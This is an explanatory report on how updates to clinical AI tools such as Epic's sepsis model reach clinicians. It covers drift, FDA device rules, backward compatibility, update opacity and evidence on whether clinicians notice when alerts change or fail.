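# Updating clinical AI: notice to clinicians, the right to defer or suspend use, and emergency fixes

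## What is a clinical AI update, and who controls it?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, such as a risk score, an alert, a possible diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. Like most software, it keeps changing after a hospital installs it. An update is any change by the vendor or the hospital that can alter the tool's outputs or what they mean to clinicians. The definition is broad because clinicians learn through use which alerts tend to be false and which patients the tool handles badly, and a change that the vendor considers minor can make that knowledge out of date.

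One common kind of tool is a sepsis risk score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a health-records company, as perhaps the most widely deployed machine learning model in health care. The model's second version scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears once the score passes the threshold that each health system chooses for itself, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

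An image reader analyses a scan, such as a mammogram, and marks areas for a radiologist to check. A text tool uses notes and results from the patient's record to draft a summary or a list of possible diagnoses. The company that sells a text tool often did not train the language model it uses. The tool sends each request to a general model, of the kind behind consumer chatbots, which another company runs on its own computers.

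### Why a working tool changes

A predictive model learns from past records. Patients, equipment and clinical practice then change, and accuracy can fall although nobody has touched the software. This is drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and split drift into three kinds. Write X for the model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts:

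- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. The patients get older, or a new scanner produces sharper images.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), either because the outcome becomes more or less common (pneumonia during the COVID-19 pandemic) or because staff start to record it differently.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the link between inputs and outcome. If a guideline lowers the blood-sugar cut-off for diabetes, the same test result now counts as disease.

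In practice the three often occur together and are hard to tell apart. Workload matters as well as accuracy. An unchanged model may still rank patients correctly while many more of them cross the alert threshold, which changes the workload. Something similar may have happened at the start of the pandemic, when sepsis alerts spiked, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

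Drift is a reason to update a model, and so are faults. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and University of Michigan researchers later tested it on almost 40,000 hospitalisations. They found an area under the curve of 63%, where Epic had reported 76–83%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. (The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; random guessing gets 50%.) The model raised alerts on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the problem may have been the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors tend to prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection,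 so the model was partly predicting what they already suspected.

Most of the remaining updates fix security holes or add new functions. A tool with a security hole may need a change within hours even if its advice is good. Hospitals usually lose little by waiting for a new function, since it doesn't correct a problem.

### What can change

The most obvious thing an update can change is the model. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, replaced a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, with a large set of small decision trees. Epic also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to its spokesperson in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). A score of 40 therefore estimates something different in each version. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 from the new version does not mean a 60%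 risk of sepsis. A clinician who sees the two versions disagree about a patient may have no way to work out why, a problem that *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses at length.

A hospital can change the alert threshold without changing the model or needing the vendor's help. Wong and colleagues studied the second version at four US health systems and found that the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory. Raising the threshold from 14 to 29 would change a great deal for the nurses who answer the alerts.

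Changes to input data and equipment are easier to overlook. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation of an AI system for breast screening in which a small software update to the mammography machine altered the images. The recall rate, the share of women whom the programme would call back for more tests, tripled, even though the AI had not changed. The evaluation was retrospective, so the figure is best read as a change in what the system flagged. A notice limited to the AI maker's own releases would not have covered this update.

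Ferrario and Hatherley also count interface redesigns, along with changes to data pipelines, thresholds and software dependencies, among the changes that can affect either the output or how a user should read it. For example, if a hospital replaces a numerical score with green, amber and red bands, the calculation stays the same, but a patient just below the amber threshold now looks the same as one at no risk.

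The last thing that can change is the general model that a text tool runs on. If the company that runs the model replaces it with a newer one, the tool's summaries may become shorter, more confidently worded or more likely to omit things, even if the vendor of the clinical product hasn't changed its own code.

### From the vendor to the bedside

Epic's update to its sepsis model is a good example because several hospitals have published what they did with it. Epic began work on the second version in February 2021 and built it using data from three health systems. Epic decided the type of model, the inputs and the training settings, and until the release only Epic could hold the update back.

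Technical staff at each hospital carried out the next step. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system of nine hospitals, Dutta and colleagues matched each of the model's inputs to the local equivalent in the record system and trained the model on about 250,000 visits by their own patients from early 2023. This gave the IT department an effective veto, because there was no local version to switch on until the work was done.

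They then ran the model in silent mode, scoring live patients without showing clinicians the scores. The trial, which Mass General Brigham ran before it had considered clinical use, covered 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases under the consensus definition, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged visits to find one true case. Whoever governs clinical software at the hospital, typically a committee of clinicians, IT staff and managers, can use figures like these to decide whether to go ahead, what threshold to set, and who should receive the alerts.

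The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did switch to the second version, after each had tuned it on its own historical data. The first version kept computing scores silently in the background, so the two could be compared directly. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alerts from either version were false, but 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, against 7% to 14% for the old.

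The clinician at the bedside has the least control over updates. At each of these sites, alerts came from the first version before the switch and from the second version after it. A doctor can disregard an alert or complain to the committee, but cannot keep the old version for her own patients.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt the second version. By Epic's count, 125 organisations were running the first version in May 2025 and 78 the second. By August, almost three years after the second version's release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had it, and more than 100 still used the first. The reasons are not clear from these counts. Some hospitals may have reviewed the update carefully and declined it, and others may have lacked the staff to do the local work. If the four study sites are typical, the hospitals that waited were using the less accurate tool.

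### Installed and hosted software

The sepsis update left hospitals with a lot of control because it could not run until they had prepared it. The same holds in general for software installed on a hospital's own systems, where a new version does nothing until someone there puts it into use. (A vendor with remote access can weaken this.)

Hosted software runs on the vendor's computers, which receive the hospital's data and return a result. The vendor can change the software for every customer at once. A hospital can hold back an update only if the vendor keeps the old version running alongside the new one, and it needs the vendor's cooperation even to run a silent trial. A text tool also depends on the company that runs its underlying general model. The tool's vendor can stay on an older model only while that company keeps it available, and the hospital may have no contract with that company.

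Installed copies of what looks like the same system can behave differently from site to site, as Ferrario and Hatherley note, because data flows and update schedules differ. A doctor who works at two hospitals may use two versions of the same sepsis score in one week. Hosting can avoid some of this, but each update then changes the tool everywhere at once.

### Which tools count as medical devices

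Whether a regulator also has a say depends on what the tool does. The US dividing line is the subject of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January 2026 to correct a version three weeks older. The earlier January version had replaced guidance from 2022, which critics thought went beyond the statute, as the law firm Covington recounts in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that is. Under that law decision support escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

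1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from equipment that takes continuous or repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

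Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, so it is a device. FDA also lists software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alert as an example of a device. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output, and it supports a decision so urgent that the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

Text tools are harder to classify. FDA sorts software by function and does not single out language models, but one of its examples comes close to describing one. The software in that example takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional revises and finalises. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. If the software also analyses the image, it is a device that FDA intends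 to oversee.

An update can therefore turn a product into a device by adding a new function. A text tool that gains the ability to read scans becomes a device. So does a cardiovascular risk score that its maker rewrites to predict events in the next 24 hours.

For a device, the maker may need FDA's agreement before it makes a significant change, unless the change is on a list that FDA authorised in advance (a predetermined change control plan). For other decision support, the vendor and the hospital make their decisions without FDA review. Even for devices, regulators do not typically monitor tools in use themselves, and Rotalinti and colleagues find that emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for this monitoring. Many of the changes described above, such as a hospital's new alert threshold, may never come before a regulator.

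### Notice, deferral, suspension and emergency patches

Four arrangements can govern the moment at which a change reaches clinicians, and each guards against a different harm.

- Notice means telling users about an update before it goes into use; the time in between is the notice period. It protects patients from habits that clinicians formed on the old version and would otherwise carry over to the new one.
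- Deferral means keeping the old version in use for a time after the new one is available. It protects against a change that works well elsewhere and badly on local patients, equipment or thresholds, which a hospital can find out only by testing.
- Suspension means stopping use of the tool for a time and working without it. It protects against outputs that staff have reason to distrust, whatever the cause, and it is among the responses that Rotalinti and colleagues suggest when a diagnostic or triage system drifts suddenly and badly.
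- An emergency patch is a fix that the vendor or hospital installs without advance notice because it judges waiting to be more dangerous. It protects against a known fault or security hole that could hurt patients during a notice period, and it exposes them to a change that nobody at the bedside has had a chance to learn.

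## Why can a more accurate update lead to worse decisions?

An update can improve a tool's accuracy and still mislead clinicians who are used to the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose tool predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. She uses it to decide whom to enrol in a costly support programme, and over the year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but errs on elderly patients. She still trusts it on those patients and makes mistakes she did not make before.

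The example is invented, but the mechanism is general. The decision the doctor makes with the tool affects patients, and that decision depends partly on how well she knows when to overrule the tool. Researchers call this knowledge her mental model of the tool. An update changes the tool without changing her mental model of it.

### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose the old version of a tool gets 85 of 100 cases right and the new version gets 90. The new version corrects 11 of the old version's 15 errors but gets 6 cases wrong that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of change with a compatibility score. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it.

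compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right = 79 ÷ 85 = 93%

Some researchers report the complement, called the negative flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines it as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Here it is 6/85, or 7%.

The two accuracy figures limit the compatibility score but don't determine it. The new version makes 10 errors. If all 10 fell on cases that the old version got right, the new version would still be right on 75 of those 85 cases, and compatibility would be 88%. If none did, it would be 100%. Finding where an update lies between those limits requires running both versions on the same patients. Hospitals that keep the old version running in the background, as the four health systems did with Epic's sepsis model, have the data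 to make this comparison.

Suppose a clinician had learned to recognise the kinds of patient on which the old version made its 15 errors. She checked those cases herself and got them all right, so all 100 of her decisions were correct. After the update she keeps checking the same 15 cases, so the tool's 11 corrections don't add any correct decisions. The 6 new errors are among the cases she no longer checks, and she accepts them. Her correct decisions fall from 100 to 94, even though the tool now gets 90 cases right instead of 85.

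Real clinicians catch only some errors. Write c for the share of the old version's errors that she was already correcting and d for the share of the new errors that she notices, and assume that she never overrules a correct output. The change in correct decisions per 100 cases is then

11 × (1 − c) − 6 × (1 − d)

If she notices none of the new errors, the update makes her decisions worse once c is above 5/11, or about 45%. If she notices half of them, the break-even value of c rises to about 73%. A newcomer who accepts every output (c = 0, d = 0) gets the full benefit of 5 more correct decisions. The update is therefore most dangerous for the people who knew the old version best to use, at least until they learn the new one.

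This arithmetic counts all errors equally, although a missed case of sepsis is usually much worse than an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes that the old errors followed a pattern. If they were random, nobody could have known which cases to check, and the more accurate version would be better.

### An experiment with an updated assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game, described in the workshop paper above and more fully in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to label objects as defective or not with the help of a software assistant called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right one. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing.

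Marvin was right 80% of the time. With these payments, a worker would earn nothing on average by either accepting everything or computing everything. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed (for example, on blue squares) and compute only those objects. Doing this perfectly would earn them 3.2 cents per object. The researchers generated the true labels at random so that workers could get better at judging Marvin but not at the task itself.

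The game lasted 150 rounds. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- For one group, Marvin's errors stayed on the same kind of object.
- For another, the errors shrank to part of the old territory, for example from blue squares to small blue squares.
- For the third, Marvin began to fail on objects that it used to get right.

The compatible update improved the joint performance of workers and their assistant, Marvin. With the incompatible update, joint performance fell below that of workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers given the update had to learn its new pattern of errors. Performance then stabilised again.

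The experiment is good evidence that the effect can happen, but a poor guide to its size in a hospital. The researchers made one wrong acceptance cancel four right ones to imitate high-stakes work. In the worst case, where all of Marvin's errors after the update fell on objects for which workers had learned to trust it, a worker who kept using her old rule would earn only 0.2 cents per object. A milder penalty would have produced a smaller drop. The workers also had a button that always gave the right answer, and they got feedback after every object. Clinicians have no such button, and they may learn how a patient fared days later or never. That delay probably makes relearning slower on a ward, though the experiment did not test how clinicians behave when a real tool changes.

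Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining happens to produce compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three prediction tasks, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They did this with both logistic regression and a small neural network.

| Task | Type of model | Area under the curve, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
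| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |

Every new model had a higher area under the curve than the old one, but got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old one had got right. The worst was a logistic regression predicting hospital deaths, which got 60% of those cases wrong. These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical hospital update, because a model trained on 200 examples is crude and few vendors replace a model with one trained on 25 times as much data. Still, the size of the improvement didn't predict compatibility, so a hospital can't assume that a much more accurate model will keep the old one's correct answers.

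### Update opacity

Relearning would be faster if clinicians could see why the tool now behaves differently. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) argues that they often can't, and calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when human experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input.

He illustrates it with two patients who are alike in every relevant respect. A doctor enters the first patient's data and gets one diagnosis. The tool is updated before she sees the second patient, and the same data now produce a different one. The newer version may be more accurate on average, but she can't tell from that which diagnosis is right for this patient. The more familiar black-box problem concerns a single version. A doctor could have a good explanation of today's output and still not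 know why last month's would have been different.

Hatherley expects two kinds of harm. First, doctors already have to reconcile their own judgement with the tool's, and now they must also weigh its present output against its past ones. A tired doctor may defer to the new version just because it is new. Second, relearning will take longer if the reason for the change is hidden, which prolongs the period of extra errors. Both harms are plausible, but neither is a measured result. Hatherley relies on the game described above for the drop in performance after an update.

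One could object that Hatherley holds software to a double standard, since colleagues change their minds without announcing it and clinical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never read. He accepts that this causes trouble too, and cites the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But he replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and that she affects far fewer decisions than software does. He adds that small changes in training data can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, which is less true of people. His reply works better for colleagues than for guidelines, which also affect huge numbers of patients and can't answer questions, although guideline committees, unlike software, usually publish their reasons.

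Hatherley considers three remedies for update opacity in particular. One is what he calls a bi-factual explanation, which would show the doctor why the current version diagnosed one condition when an earlier version diagnosed another from the same data. Most existing explanation software covers only the current version, and researchers have paid little attention to comparisons between versions. Bi-factual explanations would also be approximations that a second program produces after the fact. They could therefore give the doctor a convincing but false account of the change and make her too confident in a wrong output.

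Another option is for the developer to issue an "update card" after each update, with the new performance figures and any changes in the training population, known weaknesses and biases. This is hard to keep up if the model changes every other day. A card also describes the model in general, so it may be little help to a doctor who wants to know why the output for this patient is different. Like a comparative explanation, it also gives the doctor more to read.

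The remaining remedy is to make updates compatible in the sense defined above, so that there are fewer surprises to explain. Hatherley notes that making an update compatible tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, and that measuring compatibility requires agreement about which answers are right. He points out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition or test. When Epic introduced its second sepsis model, it also changed the definition of sepsis. An output that was correct under the old definition may be wrong under the new one, so the compatibility of that update depends on which definition the evaluator applies.

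Since none of the three is fully satisfactory, Hatherley suggests that hospitals may often do best with models simple enough for users to follow, such as a small decision tree. He notes that researchers disagree about how much accuracy this sacrifices. Epic's sepsis model became more complex and more accurate, but other things changed at the same time, including local training, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement.

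In their later paper, Ferrario and Hatherley describe update opacity as a failure of access. It can occur because nobody recorded what changed, because the record sits in technical documents that a clinician has no time to find during acute care, or because she finds the record too technical to use. On this view, a hospital can reduce some update opacity with better record-keeping and clearer writing, even if the model itself remains a black box.

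### Compatibility for risk scores

The basic compatibility score works only if each output is either right or wrong. A risk score of 40 is neither until someone sets a threshold. Hospitals choose different thresholds for Epic's sepsis model, so the same update could have a different compatibility score at each hospital. Some tools have no fixed threshold, and a doctor may use them only to decide whom to see first.

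Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, avoid this problem by counting pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death or sepsis, and the other did not. A version ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the patient who had the outcome.

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs the old version ranked correctly

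In symbols, let o and u be the scores from the original and updated versions, let i run over patients without the outcome and j over patients with it, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

C = Σ 1[o(i) < o(j)] × 1[u(i) < u(j)] ÷ Σ 1[o(i) < o(j)]

Their illustration has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new version ranks 28 correctly. Both versions get 25 of the same pairs right, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%. With thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy, the old version classifies 9 of the 11 patients correctly. The new version classifies 8 of those 9 correctly, so the basic score is 8/9, or 89%.

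Since the area under the curve is the share of all pairs that a version ranks correctly, it sets a lower limit on rank-based compatibility, by the same reasoning that gave 88% in the earlier example. For an update that improves the area under the curve, it is

(AUC old + AUC new − 1) ÷ AUC old

If an update raises the area under the ROC curve from 0.70 to 0.80, the new version must correctly rank at least 71% of the pairs of patients that the old version ranked correctly. This minimum rises as the new version improves, so greater accuracy partly helps compatibility with the old version.

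Ötles and colleagues suggest using the basic score for tools that send an alert at a fixed threshold, as many sepsis tools do, and the rank-based score for tools that help clinicians prioritise. That seems sensible, but it is a conjecture about how clinicians think. They did no user study and acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score.

### What compatibility costs

The compatibility score does not reward an update for keeping the old version's errors. An update that corrected every old error and introduced no new ones would score 100%. But if developers pursue a high score by training the new model to imitate the old one, it tends to copy the mistakes as well as the successes. Bansal and colleagues compared two forms of imitation with a method that adds a penalty only for errors on cases that the old model got right. The penalty worked best on all three of their tasks.

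The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. When Bansal and colleagues increased the penalty step by step, their logistic regression models at first became more compatible with little loss of performance. Further increases reduced performance more, and high compatibility could require a substantial loss.

Ötles and colleagues used the records of 8,577 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public research database, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. They trained and tuned the original model on 1,000 patients and the updated models on 5,000, and held back 2,577 for evaluation. The researchers repeated the procedure 40 times with different random splits. They compared the best of 150 conventionally trained updates with updates trained to avoid misranking pairs of patients that the original model had ranked correctly.

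With equal weight on accuracy and compatibility, the special training raised rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The share of previously correctly ranked pairs that the update got wrong fell by about a third, from 5.3% to 3.4%. The area under the curve was 0.009 lower, with an interval from 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher. Of the 121 combinations of weights the researchers tried, 57 significantly improved compatibility without significantly reducing the area under the curve.

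"Without a significant loss" does not mean that there was no loss. The interval above is compatible with a drop larger than the gain in compatibility, and the average area under the curve fell in most of the 121 combinations. Evidence from outside medicine is more encouraging. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer negative flips with equal or better accuracy on two standard image collections, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, but classifying everyday pictures is very different from predicting death in intensive care. Together, these results suggest that moderate compatibility can be achieved with little loss of performance, but that complete compatibility may cause a large loss.

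Whether even a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on who uses the tool. In the 100-case example, a more compatible update might get 89 right instead of 90 but break only 2 of the old version's correct answers instead of 6. The experienced clinician, who corrected all of the old errors but notices none of the new ones, would then lose 2 correct decisions instead of 6. The newcomer, who accepts every answer, would gain 4 instead of 5. The experienced clinician benefits only until she would have relearned the tool anyway, while the loss of accuracy lasts as long as the version stays in use. The case for compatibility is therefore strongest where staff are experienced, relearning is slow and updates are frequent.

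In principle, a developer could tailor the penalty to each user's experience. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes this to improve the trade-off, and its results vary widely from user to user. Tailoring it would require a hospital to run different versions of the same tool for different clinicians, which would create problems when they discuss the same patient.

### Repeated retraining and its effect on subgroups

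The studies so far look at a single update, but a vendor may retrain a model many times. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, simulated repeated retraining with four public datasets. These held about 11,300 patient-weeks of continuous glucose monitoring from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model had to predict high-risk weeks, those with more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

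The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies as new batches arrived:

- full retraining on all past data
- retraining on the most recent batch only
- retraining on a random sample of past data, about the size of one batch
- no retraining

Full retraining and random sampling did best, with an average area under the curve of about 0.65 and 0.64, respectively. Models retrained on the latest batch alone scored about 0.61, roughly the same as models that were never updated. A vendor that retrained only on the latest batch would have put clinicians through repeated changes for almost no gain in accuracy. Full retraining also gave the most stable predictions, meaning that models trained on resampled versions of the same data disagreed less often.

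Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk. This differs from the negative flip rate because it counts corrections as well as new errors. (The example of 100 cases would have 17 flips, 11 good and 6 bad.) At most 7% of predictions can therefore have become newly wrong in one step. However, this limit comes from a weak model, with an area under the curve near 0.65. Many patients probably sit close to its threshold, where a small change is enough to flip their predictions.

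An overall rate can hide where the changes fall. In the earlier example, suppose that 10 of the 85 cases that the old version got right were patients over 80, and that all 6 new errors were among them. Compatibility would still be 93% overall, but only 40% for those patients. Bilionis and colleagues found differences of this general kind, though much smaller. They called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped across successive retrainings, and compared the shares of unstable patients in each group:

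| Groups compared | Share with unstable predictions |
|---|---|
| Older / younger children | 4.22% / 1.29% |
| Female / male | 5.16% / 4.22% |
| Lower / higher household income | 5.38% / 3.59% |
| Lower / higher caregiver education | 5.11% / 4.44% |

Only the age difference is large. The gaps for sex and education are under one percentage point in a study of fewer than 500 patients, so they could easily be noise. But Bilionis and colleagues report that the direction of the differences was consistent across several of the datasets, and that the overall area under the curve did not always show them.

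The study also tested a safeguard in which the model withholds predictions for patients unlike those in its training data and refers them to a clinician. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate. But 8.41% of patients from lower-income households had predictions withheld in more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.28% of those from higher-income households. No clinicians took part, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed the flipped predictions or decided differently because of them.

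## Do clinicians notice when a tool changes, and what do they do?

Clinicians seem to notice quickly when a tool starts interrupting them more often, but much more slowly when it stops warning them. Most of the evidence comes from simple alerts that broke, because hardly anyone has studied how clinicians respond when a vendor updates an AI tool. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared clinicians' decisions before and after a version change, or compared clinicians who knew about a change with those who didn't.

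The evidence that does exist varies in how closely it bears on the question. From closest to most distant, it covers:

1. Clinicians using a deployed tool that changed. A few of these cases involve AI, but most involve alerts that follow fixed rules.
2. Clinicians doing simulated tasks with a tool that changes partway through. The search found no studies of this kind.
3. Lay people in experiments, mainly the game in which Bansal and colleagues changed a software assistant's errors.
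4. Clinicians using a tool that stays the same. These studies show how often doctors give up their own diagnosis when software disagrees with it, which gives some idea of how they would treat a new version's errors.

### AI tools that changed during use

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, a text tool that checked a clinician's notes for mistakes when she pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background of every visit and shows a green, yellow or red result. A red result opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, so users could hardly miss the change.

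Korom and colleagues then studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show how clinicians reacted to the switch itself, which would require comparing the same clinicians before and after it.

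Two of the results do bear on adaptation. The share of visits in which the tool's first result was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger it. The reduction in errors also grew after an initial induction period. But Penda kept revising the tool during that period, and afterwards it began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Some of the fall in red results could therefore reflect changes to the tool, and the larger effect on errors could come from practice, encouragement or a better tool. (Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.)

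*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a case closer to an ordinary update, in which a developer revised a model while radiologists were using it in routine practice. Radiologists who volunteered could press one button to agree with an output and another to disagree, and the researchers passed the responses to the developer. A rise in agreement after an update would be hard to interpret, because the new version could be more accurate, or radiologists could have got used to its errors or stopped checking for them. To tell which, researchers would need to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the output and what the patient turned out to have.

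Several breast screening studies have also examined changes in AI output, but not how radiologists reacted to them. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran an AI system on three years of past images from a UK screening programme. This appears to be the evaluation, described earlier, in which an update to the mammography machine tripled the recall rate. With a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers were found at screening (91%) and 47 of the 138 whose cancers were found between screening rounds (34%). Recalibration can therefore deal with this kind of change if somebody notices it. Because the study was retrospective, it couldn't test whether radiologists would have noticed.

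Three more recent papers have the same gap, because their subject is the accuracy of the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI was run at 12 sites without affecting care, a shift in the data required a new threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tests one algorithm on three machines, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions of a single model.

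### Alerts that changed by accident

The most detailed evidence on whether clinicians notice changes comes from *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), which investigated four faults in alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four began with a change whose effects the people responsible did not expect, so nobody could have warned users about those effects.

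| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's internal code | 9,774 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | It failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers looked at graphs of alert counts |
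| Reminders of all kinds | An upgrade to the record software | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Many users reported it at once |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a reboot | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

Wright and colleagues estimated the effects by modeling each alert's normal daily count and comparing the prediction with the actual count. The figures count alerts, not patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

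The amiodarone fault would have been hard for any doctor to spot. Amiodarone is a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid, and the alert suggested a yearly blood test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. Patients already on the drug kept its old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients got the new code but weren't due an alert for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and after that alerts gradually became rarer as new patients replaced existing ones.

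The lead alert for two-year-olds stopped completely, so clinicians no longer received about 208 alerts a day, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule and left the values blank, so no child could meet them. Someone later removed the conditions. Neither change was recorded. The person who removed them may have noticed the fault, but Wright and colleagues found no record of a complaint that led to the repair.

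Size alone does not explain which faults users reported. They complained almost immediately when the antiplatelet alert rose to less than four times its usual level, but missed the lead alert's fall to zero, which lasted over two years. A likely reason is that reminders also don't appear for patients who don't need them, so a doctor who sees no prompt for a lead test can reasonably assume that the child has had it.

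A larger collection of cases supports the limited evidence from the four at one hospital. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. Of these, 37 were present from the day the alert went live, and 31 began later, when something changed around a working alert. Alerts appeared when they shouldn't have in 33 cases, failed to appear in 18, and showed the wrong text or action or slowed the record system down in the other 17. Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. At one hospital, a fault cut off all recommendations from an outside service that assessed orders for scans. The alert went from over 1,000 appearances a day to none for four days, but nobody complained, and the fault was found by automated monitoring.

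The true share of missing alerts is probably higher than 18 in 68. Most of the cases came from interviews and surveys, where staff could only report faults they knew about. The researchers also checked daily alert counts from four organisations and found several faults nobody there had known about.

### What this implies for AI updates

An AI update may be harder to notice than most of these faults. During the system-wide spike at Brigham, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear, which were obviously wrong. But if an updated tool gives a sepsis score of 40 to a patient it would have scored 25 last month, the score doesn't look wrong. To suspect a change, a clinician would need to remember how the tool had scored similar patients.

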